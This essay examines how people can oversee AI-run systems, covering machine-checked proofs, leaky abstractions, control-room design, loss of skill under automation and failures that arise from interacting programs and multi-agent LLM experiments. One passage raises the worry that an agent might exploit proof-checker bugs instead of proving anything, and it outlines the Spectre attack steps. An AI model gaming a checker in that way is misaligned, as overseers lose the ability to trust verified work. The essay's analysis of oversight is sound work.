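Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup> for natural numbers a, b and c and powers n of three or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. That mistake would do little harm, because no proof of the false statement could pass. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, since a proof could pass without establishing anything interesting.

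Buzzard also looked at the 290 results with Lean code in a large collection that OpenAI released in October. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. So in roughly one case in eight, someone who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" would be wrong to assume that the computer had checked its main theorem.

OpenAI's Lean proof on the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a slightly slower method than the one in its paper. Szeider checked the formal statement and found it correct for that slower method, which still refutes the hypothesis (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers described something closer to an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, noticed the gap on the day of the announcement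 and reported checks that closed it eleven days later.

A correct statement can still mislead someone who doesn't know what it implies. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm achieving OpenAI's main bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. A manager who heard that AI had found a faster way to solve 3-SAT might expect better delivery schedules or chip designs. But the theorem is about how the time grows as problems become indefinitely large, and no problem the company will ever have is large enough for the algorithm to help.

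Trusting a checked proof also means assuming that the checker is correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models helped people find a burst of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. In response, the Lean community built more independent checkers, including one by Breitner that has itself been the subject of a formal proof. The Riemann proof passed several of them. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two credit ratings based on the same data, because programmers wrote the checkers separately and are unlikely to have made the same mistake in each.

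How much a person has to read depends on the statement, not on the length of the proof. The Riemann proof was fairly easy to accept because the Mathlib library already contained a statement of the hypothesis built on definitions that experts had checked. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry, is harder to state. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved a Lean version, but understanding what it proved requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

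Most software is more like the second case. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, met its specification. The code was about 8,700 lines of C, and the top-level specification was about 4,900 lines of formal logic. The specification leaves out many details, but it is still too long and technical to serve as a summary for a minister. The proof also assumed that the hardware and the C compiler worked correctly. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a full specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. It adds that verified parts still have to work with unverified databases, caches and outside libraries.

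The article puts the largest Lean software project at 150,000 to 200,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the size of the Linux kernel. Proofs are becoming much easier to produce, and Anthropic has generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem alone, so the shortage of proofs may not last. A bank could soon have a machine-checked proof that its payment system meets a specification. It would still need someone able to read that specification and notice that it didn't cover what happens when the database fails halfway through a payment.

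## Leaky abstractions and the ability to look beneath them

To a bank's customers, a payment either happens or it doesn't. In the database underneath, it is a series of steps, and a failure halfway through can take money out of one account without adding it to another. This is a leak, because a detail that customers normally ignore has changed something they care about. Somebody then has to *drill down*, or go from a summary to the detail beneath it, to check or repair something.

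Kernel maintainers examine the lower layers of a system when an update leaves screens dark, and auditors do the same when the accounts don't add up. The hopeful argument about AI depends on AI-run systems keeping the features that make layered oversight work, including people's ability to examine the lower layers. People could lose that ability by delegating work to AI.

### Speed, failures and secrets

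The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, a set of rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. A program that sends a message with TCP can expect it to arrive complete and in order. But TCP works on top of IP, a simpler system that offers no such guarantee. IP carries the message in small pieces called packets, which can go missing or arrive damaged or out of order. TCP software checks what has arrived, resends missing packets and puts everything in order.

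When packet loss is rare, it barely affects the program above. If one packet in a hundred goes missing at random, the sender transmits about 101 packets for every 100 that get through. If half go missing, it transmits about 200 and also has to wait before resending each lost packet, so the connection becomes very slow. If a pet snake has chewed through the network cable, as in one of Spolsky's examples, resending won't help. A programmer who knows only about TCP will see that the connection is slow or dead but not why.

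*How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* (Ediger, 2022) lists performance, availability and security among the things that leaks can damage. A leak can let through a slowdown, a failure or secret data.

In Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood describes how a leaky abstraction slowed a database request. A tool let programmers request records in their usual programming language and translated each request for the database. Fetching the 48 most recent questions this way took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only their ID numbers took 260 milliseconds, and fetching one question by its number took 3, so fetching the numbers and then each question separately would have taken 404. Both methods give the same result, but programmers could not tell from the original request that it would take about twice as long.

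Failures can be harder to recognise. In another of Spolsky's examples, a mail server looks up each user's forwarding instructions in a file that may be on a different machine, but the software treats the file as local. When the other machine goes down, the server finds no file and behaves as if the user had never asked for forwarding. It doesn't forward the messages, and it reports no error.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a leak of secret data. Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program has to check whether a request is allowed, the processor guesses the result and starts on the next steps before the check is complete. If the guess was wrong, it throws away the results, and the program continues as if those steps had never happened. But the processor has also copied some data into its cache, a small and very fast memory, and it leaves that data there.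 In one form of the attack:

1. The attacker makes many permitted requests, so that the processor comes to guess "allowed".
2. The attacker makes a forbidden request. The processor guesses "allowed" again, reads a secret number between 0 and 255, and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to load.
3. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the place it loaded is still in the cache.
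4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the number.

Every program involved still gets the right answers. As with compilers, the specification doesn't cover timing, so a processor could meet it and still leak passwords. Manufacturers had used this kind of guessing since the 1990s.

Users notice a slow page, and someone eventually notices a missing message, but the victim of a Spectre attack sees nothing unusual. Overseers who rely on complaints, as Torvalds largely does, would not hear about the attack.

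### When a leak does little harm

Some programmers think Spolsky's law goes too far. Coding Horror quotes one who calls it "overly dogmatic" and gives the example of software for calculating with very large whole numbers, which produces the same answers no matter how the processor multiplies. But the way the processor multiplies does affect how long the calculations take.

Ediger makes a better objection, that some abstractions are "completely watertight in the ways that matter". Programmers hardly ever worry that a processor will add two numbers wrongly. Where a memory fault would be costly, companies buy error-correcting memory instead of changing the software. Ediger also cites CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

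Spolsky and Ediger can both be right, because Ediger's claim depends on knowing which ways matter. The time a processor takes to read from memory seemed unrelated to the secrecy of passwords until researchers found a connection.

A leak may also do little harm if somebody can trace and repair it. Atwood kept using the translation tool because it made most code easier to write, and he wrote the slow requests by hand in the database's own language. He could do this only because he knew what the database was doing. Spolsky had drawn the same lesson, that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." He added that one leak can take a programmer two weeks to figure out.

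Layered oversight can therefore still work when abstractions leak, as long as someone, or a tool that people can trust, can examine the layers beneath. That person doesn't have to be in charge. Torvalds could not repair most graphics faults himself, but the maintainers below Airlie can.

### Five descriptions of one plant

Designers of nuclear and chemical plants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Plant operators cannot see inside the machinery, and they must handle faults nobody foresaw. *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) proposed using computers to combine a plant's measurements into information at several levels of abstraction.

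Control rooms traditionally had a separate dial for each sensor. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) compares this to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while seeing only 15 gauges, which show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. Even if every reading is correct, a person would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped.

Rasmussen's alternative was the *abstraction hierarchy*, which has five levels. The right-hand column below shows it applied to DURESS, a simulated plant that Vicente built for experiments. An operator must keep the plant's two water tanks at different temperatures while meeting a changing demand for water from each.

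| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the plant is for | Water at 40 degrees from one tank and 20 from the other, in the amounts demanded |
| Abstract function | Quantities that obey physical laws | Water and energy entering, staying in and leaving each tank |
| General function | Processes | Water flowing and heat passing into it |
| Physical function | Equipment and its settings | Eight valves, two pumps and two heaters |
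| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | In a real plant, the position and appearance of each valve |

Each level of Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the whole plant in different terms, whereas going up a level in the Linux kernel means treating a larger group of parts as one unit. Going up Rasmussen's hierarchy explains why something happens, and going down explains how. An operator who asks why a valve is open can find out one level up that it is sending water to the first tank, and higher still that this water is replacing what leaves the tank.

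A system can often serve the same purpose in more than one way. In DURESS, either of the two water supplies can feed either tank, so an operator who loses a pump can look one level up to see what any replacement has to achieve.

The level of physical laws is especially useful when a fault occurs that nobody foresaw. Suppose water enters a tank at 10 litres a second and leaves at 7. The tank should gain 3 litres a second. If it gains only 1, either 2 litres a second are escaping somewhere or a gauge is wrong. Each reading might look normal by itself, but comparing all three reveals the problem. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that the conservation of mass and energy holds during faults too, so this check works even if the designer never imagined the fault.

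The layered display for DURESS makes such relationships visible. For example, a line joins the rate at which water enters a tank to the rate at which it leaves. When the line is vertical, the rates are equal and the water level should stay constant.

Operators still depend on what the designer chose to measure. As Vicente and Rasmussen write, "You have to trust the designer". In the shoe example, a sixteenth meter for the tension in the laces would have helped, but nobody had thought that tension would matter.

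### Experiments with the layered display

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment on DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation. One group used a layered display and the other a conventional diagram of the pipes and equipment. Both groups started, adjusted and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. The group with the layered display generally noticed faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster, though individuals differed substantially.

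This is direct evidence that layers help people handle faults, but Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* describes two weaknesses in such fault experiments. The same fault can be hard for one participant and irrelevant to another who isn't using the broken part. And a group that handles faults better might simply be better at running the plant in general.

They tried to avoid both problems by changing how quickly the whole plant responded. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, operated the simulation for about 25 hours each. In each of 80 trials, they had to start the plant and keep both temperatures and both water flows on target for five minutes. In nearly all of the first 60 trials, the equipment responded at its normal speed. In the last 20, the speed varied unpredictably from ten times as fast to ten times as slow. The students'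 times increased by these amounts compared with matching trials at normal speed:

| | Conventional diagram | Layered display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the trial | 43% | 24% |
| Time first to reach the targets | 99% | 93% |
| Time to settle down after reaching them | 112% | 58% |

The layered display made little difference to how soon the students first reached the targets, but it helped them keep the plant steady afterwards. When asked to write instructions for someone else, five of the eight students with the conventional diagram still described only one way of running the plant, while all eight with the layered display described different methods for different conditions.

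Two students coped well without the layered display because they had worked out a rule. The correct setting for the first heater always equalled the demand for water from the first tank, and the correct setting for the second heater was a third of the demand from the second tank. People can evidently make up for a missing level by reasoning, at least when the plant is simple enough to describe with two short equations.

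In a second experiment, 16 other students used the layered display, and some of its scales were later changed unpredictably. Changing the scales on the upper-level graphics increased completion times by 33%, while changing those for individual valves, pumps and heaters increased them by 14%. The students had come to depend more on the upper-level graphics than on the equipment readings, even though they could see both.

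These were small experiments with students and a simple plant, and the last two varied the equipment's speed or the display rather than which parts were broken. Together with the six-month study, they are still good evidence that people adapt better when they can see several levels at once.

It is harder to say whether the same would be true of a firm or a codebase, because physical laws determined the most useful level in DURESS. Water that leaves a tank has to go somewhere. Money is the closest equivalent in a firm, since a payment that leaves one account should arrive in another, and an auditor can find a discrepancy without knowing what caused it. No similar law connects a sales team's weekly summary to what the team told its customers.

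*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) suggests similar displays for AI coding tools, with output at several levels from a rough outline to finished code. A programmer could then move between levels, but would have no check as reliable as the conservation of mass to expose a mismatch between the outline and the code.

### A light that showed the command

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a control room light that correctly summarized a valve's position in normal operation, but not when the valve failed. On 28 March 1979, the valve opened to relieve pressure in one of the reactors and then failed to close. The light went out when the system sent the valve the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

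Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because a gauge in another part of the system appeared to show too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

As long as the valve responded correctly to its signals, the light accurately showed the valve's position. Years of good readings would not have revealed whether the light showed that the valve was closed or only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

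The operators did have other evidence, since the pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they discounted it because the valve had leaked before. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) adds that fragmented alarms and a printer that produced one line at a time made it slower for them to work out the plant's condition. They had plenty of detail but no quick way to find the part that mattered. Someone who had recently arrived stopped the water escaping by closing a backup valve.

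A display of water entering and leaving might have helped, but only if it showed the measured flow. If its designers had used the signal sent to the valve to calculate the flow, the display would have been wrong in the same way as the light, but more convincing.

Control-room design has improved, but similar problems remain. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) studied incidents in modern control rooms and included a category for misleading displays, such as unclear status indicators and valve directions shown in reverse. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) recommends letting users investigate each reading when a screen combines several into one. This rule is sensible, but it would not have been enough at Three Mile Island if the only reading beneath the light had been the signal that controlled it.

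AI agents could easily produce summaries of the same kind. A dashboard might mark a refund as complete when an agent issues the instruction to pay, whether or not the customer receives the money. If the money never arrives, an overseer who looks beneath the dashboard at the agent's records will still find the instruction correctly recorded. They would have to check the customer's bank account to discover the problem.

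### What happens to skill after delegation

Someone who can see the details beneath an abstraction still has to understand them. Haldar, who writes a blog about AI agents, asks whether a person who has approved an agent's work a hundred times could fix it when the next attempt fails. Industrial psychologists asked much the same question about automated factories more than 40 years ago.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make human skill more important but harder to keep. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when they occur, which is when the plant is likely to need unusual and skilful handling.

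Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge thought people could acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Some people worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations of operators would never gain.

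An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have time to do that.

Watching for problems is no easier, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarms fail.

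Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a small hole, a controller may keep the water level steady by opening the supply valve a little further each hour. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly drops. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for such unusual control movements and make their own failures obvious.

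Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training for those has to teach general strategies. The best automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

The best-known recent field evidence comes from a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

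Critics have raised serious objections to reading this as a large loss of skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many growths they were likely to have. Neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI did not improve detection.

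*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains why comparisons of this kind cannot show whether people have lost skill. A decline could also come from less effort, different cases or a trend that was already under way. The paper recommends measuring people's skill first, introducing the AI to teams in random order, and later testing how well people find errors without the AI. Researchers could plant some of the errors so that they know what there is to find. Engineering teams could be good subjects, because researchers can break a copy of a software system without hurting anyone.

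So far, the case that engineers are losing touch with their systems rests mostly on argument and on companies' descriptions of their own tools, though those descriptions do show that engineers are getting less practice. *DrP* (2025) describes a platform that Meta uses to investigate faults automatically. In a simulated comparison of three investigations, from simple to complex, the recommended manual procedure took roughly 4 to 20 times as many steps as using the platform, which left the engineer only the step of reading the result. Meta counts it as a benefit that junior engineers can now handle complex investigations, but those engineers may never learn to carry one out without the platform.

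InfoQ (2026) calls the likely effect the Leftover Principle, by which automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the unusual and difficult problems. Suppose ten engineers handle 1,000 incidents a year, or about 100 each, and 20 of the incidents are hard. If AI resolves 95% of the routine incidents and none of the hard ones, 69 remain, or about seven per engineer. Hard incidents rise from 2% to 29% of the engineers' work, and they lose nearly all the easier incidents that used to prepare them for the hard ones.

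Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers lose awareness before they lose skill. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice a small discrepancy today, while one who has left that service to AI will not. This loss of awareness could begin within days, long before anyone forgets how to debug a program.

An engineer who doesn't understand a piece of code usually asks another engineer. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache says that when part of a live system fails, an engineer looks up who wrote the code and asks that person for help. The engineer can still find a name in the records, but that person may have prompted an AI to write the code and know little more about it than the engineer who is asking.

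### Letting AI do the drilling down

All this may matter less if AI can investigate the faults itself. An AI agent can read records far faster than a person, and it doesn't get bored. Google's *AI in SRE* describes the company's work on agents that take over complex duties from the engineers who respond to faults. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that an AI system resolved well-understood kinds of network incidents about a hundred times as fast as people following the traditional process. The system works from written playbooks, which preserve knowledge that was previously only in senior engineers' heads.

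AI can also find things that people would miss. One New Year's Eve, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to look into a series of server errors. Within seconds it had traced them to a fault in the code that handles images. It then looked at who had sent the failing requests and found 200 accounts each sending 22 images at the same moment, and about 4,000 accounts created simultaneously. The engineer said he would have recorded the problem as a bug and missed the fraud.

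This reply is strong for familiar faults, and the New Year's Eve case suggests that it also applies to some unfamiliar ones. An AI investigator could be the trusted tool that layered oversight needs. But the speed figures cover only well-understood incidents, and Bainbridge was worried about the rest. If the investigator fails on a less understood one, the engineers who take over will have had less practice than before.

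People also need some way to judge what the investigator reports. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task". One of Bainbridge's suggestions was to make the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Companies that adopt AI to resolve faults faster will be reluctant to accept the lost efficiency.

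Checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it, though. A person who could never have worked out that the valve at Three Mile Island was open could still close the backup valve and see whether the pressure recovered. Such a check requires only a testable prediction, so the person doesn't have to trust the AI's explanation.

The person still needs to choose the right test. Claude's repair of Vendetect stopped the crash but failed a better test: whether the tool still found copied code. A developer could think of that test without knowing how the faulty function worked, but had to know Vendetect's purpose, which is the top level of Rasmussen's hierarchy.

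Overseers would also need to see where to step in. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven AI agents running in separate text windows and cannot see how a decision in one affects the work in another. Adomaitis would prefer an interface more like a strategy game, in which a player can see the whole map and zoom in on one unit, so that people can "enter at the right level, at the right time". The DURESS results give some reason to think this would help.

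A good display and a good investigator do not help if nobody thinks to investigate. Spectre caused no alarms, slow pages or complaints. Researchers found it by looking for weaknesses in processors that seemed to be working perfectly. An overseer who has AI examine the lower layers only when something looks wrong would never have had it examine those processors.

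## Failures that come from interactions between parts

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used simple programs to set the price of a biology textbook. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how each program responded to the other's price until both sellers were asking $24 million. Suppose one program always charged 0.2% less than its rival, to win sales, and the other always charged 27% more. Either rule could make sense for its owner, but together they raise the price by almost 27% a round, so a book that starts at $100 passes $24 million in the 53rd round.

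A person can find the cause of a leak by examining the right part, but would find nothing wrong inside either program. When a failure comes from an interaction, every part can meet its specification, so drilling down into one part at a time may never reveal the problem.

### More combinations than anyone can check

A system of 100 modules contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At ten minutes each, one person working full time would need about five months to examine every pair and more than 13 years to examine every group of three.

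Checking every pair of parts can miss failures that involve three or more. Suppose three hospital wards share a backup generator that can power only two of them. A check of every pair finds no fault, because the generator can supply any two wards that lose mains power. But if all three lose mains power at once, at least one ward will have no electricity.

A hierarchy has no place to record most of these combinations. If the 100 modules form ten groups of ten, the group descriptions can cover 450 pairs and 1,200 triples of modules. The other 4,500 pairs and 160,500 triples cross group boundaries. One level up, people see only the ten groups, which form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

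In a near-decomposable system, most of the unexamined combinations hardly matter, but a person could understand all 100 modules and all ten groups and still miss one that matters.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. He classified systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* is the extent to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little spare time or capacity to absorb it.

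| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

In a nuclear plant, an unexpected interaction between parts can spread before the operators work out what is happening, as at Three Mile Island. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but most of them are not urgent. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers can usually see how its parts affect each other.

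Perrow also doubted that better management would prevent these failures. Operators of a complex system need freedom to respond to surprises, but in a tightly coupled system they have to carry out a central plan at once. He thought no organisation could do both well. Adding safety devices may not help either, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to avoid such failures despite their complexity. These *high-reliability organisations* included aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power stations. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine operations, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly,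 treat small errors as warnings and have several people watch the same operation.

The carriers are good evidence that an organisation can combine central rules with local judgement. They are weaker evidence that accidents are avoidable, because a long run without a disaster may be partly luck, and Perrow expected disasters to be rare. Combining rules with judgement depends on experienced people who watch the work closely, and an AI-run system might have few of them.

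The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether parts and people are reliable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she discusses NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Unfolding the landing legs produced a brief false signal in their sensors, which was normal for that design. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, and they had written the software accordingly. Investigators concluded that the software had probably switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have saved the craft.

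In Leveson's view, safety is a property of the whole system. Designers should first write down what must never happen as a set of constraints, then make sure some person or device has the information and power to enforce each one. For the lander, one constraint would be that the engines keep running until the craft is on the ground. To enforce it, the software would need a reliable measure of height as well as the leg sensors.

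A constraint like this is useful to overseers because it is short. It rules out every combination of events that could stop the engines early, without anyone having to list them. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and the enforcement has to work. On 6 May 2010, American stock markets had many safeguards, and most of them worked as intended.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day on bad news from Europe. Shortly after 2:30 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

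A joint staff report by the two market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described what followed. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. Few other buyers remained, so these traders sold mostly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

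This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If traders passed the same contracts around until volume reached 80,000, it would aim to sell 7,200, although no new buyers had appeared. Volume is usually a fair sign that a market can absorb a large sale, but here part of the volume was a reaction to the sale itself.

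At 2:45:28 the price of the futures fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which runs the exchange. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling, and those of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent while the futures were recovering. The New York Stock Exchange had switched some shares to a slower form of trading. CME Group says orders then moved to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers and did not necessarily follow the same rule. A safeguard that worked on one exchange may therefore have made prices worse on another.

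Anyone watching a share index could see that prices had collapsed, but not why. The pause ended the fall in futures long before people understood what had caused it. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the regulators' staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days and their main report after almost five months. In the meantime, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers in one survey blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading".

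*The Flash Crash*, the study that quotes this survey, concluded from detailed trading records that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash. They had traded much as they did on the three previous days. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the official report had impressive graphs but "few convincing answers". People were still adding to the explanation in 2015, when American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market on the day of the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

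CME Group (2010) said that its markets had "functioned properly" throughout the day and that its controls had "operated as designed". The company had an interest in saying so. But if it was right, inspecting those controls one by one beforehand would have given no warning.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia. The disruption lasted more than 15 hours and affected Slack, Snapchat and many other services, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

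AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the automation that maintained the database's internet address. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They worked independently so that the others could continue if one failed. On that night they collided:

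1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were far out of date, including the old plan that was now in use.

The database then had no address. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

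AWS calls the cause a "latent defect", so the parts did not quite all meet their specifications. But each Enactor followed its procedure and would have been harmless alone. They could collide only because AWS had added extra copies for reliability, and Perrow warned about this kind of accident.

Engineers identified the address system as the source within 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 am. They had an advantage over the flash crash investigators because one company owned all the parts and their records. Even so, the repair set off new problems.

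The system that manages AWS's physical servers must use the database to renew a kind of lease on each server every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, and about 75 minutes later the system had restored all the leases.

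New servers could start again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. A separate program tested the servers before these settings arrived, could not reach them, and removed them from service even though they were working. If the next test succeeded, the program put them back. The repeated switching overloaded the program, and the overload triggered an automatic safeguard that removed still more capacity. Anyone who trusted the test results would have thought that healthy servers were failing. Engineers ended this problem at 9:36 am by turning off the safeguard.

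### What happens when many AI agents interact

AI agents choose their own actions instead of following fixed procedures as the programs at AWS did, so their interactions are harder to list in advance. Hammond and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents collude when people want them to compete.

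One of their experiments is close to a pure interaction failure. They trained one language model to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, although each followed the rule it had learned. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used models that are now old, so these figures don't predict failure rates in real traffic.

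Newer experiments produced collective failures without giving agents incompatible rules. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all run by the same model. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but each withdrawal could force it to sell assets at a loss, which gave the others more reason to leave. Across trials with seven different models, the bank failed 77% of the time, though nobody had told any agent to cause trouble. Fu, Xu and Ren had chosen finances that put the bank close to failure, so real banks would not necessarily fail as often.

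Agents can also follow a crowd they have created. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of 720 agents. Each agent in turn chose four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, early favourites gained a lasting advantage. Parallel groups using the same model ended up with different favourites.

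In an older experiment with people, the popularity of songs in 15 of 16 groups moved back towards listeners' independent preferences. The AI groups showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics.

More capable models followed the crowd less, which might suggest that interactions will become safer as AI improves. But agents can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading situations. They measured the part of each model's decisions that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. These deviations were more alike between more capable models. If one agent's deviation has variance v, and r is the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average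 over N agents is

v × r + v × (1 − r) ÷ N

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. In this experiment, v was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so adding agents could remove at most about half of the variance.

Similar behaviour among agents can help or harm a system. In a simulated market with accurate information, replacing random traders with AI agents moved prices closer to true value. But when every agent kept receiving the same false commentary, a market of only AI traders had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline. An overseer who had tested one trader with accurate information would have had no reason to expect these errors.

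A high-level view can miss some collective failures. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports 43 experiments in which a total of 154 agents shared a limited resource. None settled into the steady pattern of requests that would have kept demand under control. Some contributed to repeated overloads, while others went without the resource for up to 100 rounds, a failure that an overload alarm would not detect.

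There is less evidence from outside simulations. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on computers. The researchers saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study consists of selected cases, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Other warnings are still conjecture. Mathematical models of learning agents can become chaotic, with tiny initial differences leading to completely different outcomes, and this becomes more common as the number of agents grows. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case in frontier AI systems. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes that groups of well-behaved models may cross a "risk horizon" and become unstable. The bank experiment supports the general worry but does not show that a common threshold exists.

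### What engineers can do, and what it costs

The most direct reply to Perrow is to loosen the coupling by adding spare capacity, time or alternative routes. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with the data in Virginia. Slack costs money and can slow a system down, so competition tends to remove it. Besides limiting harm, slack can make a system somewhat easier to understand, because fewer distant parts affect each other and people have longer to work out what is happening.

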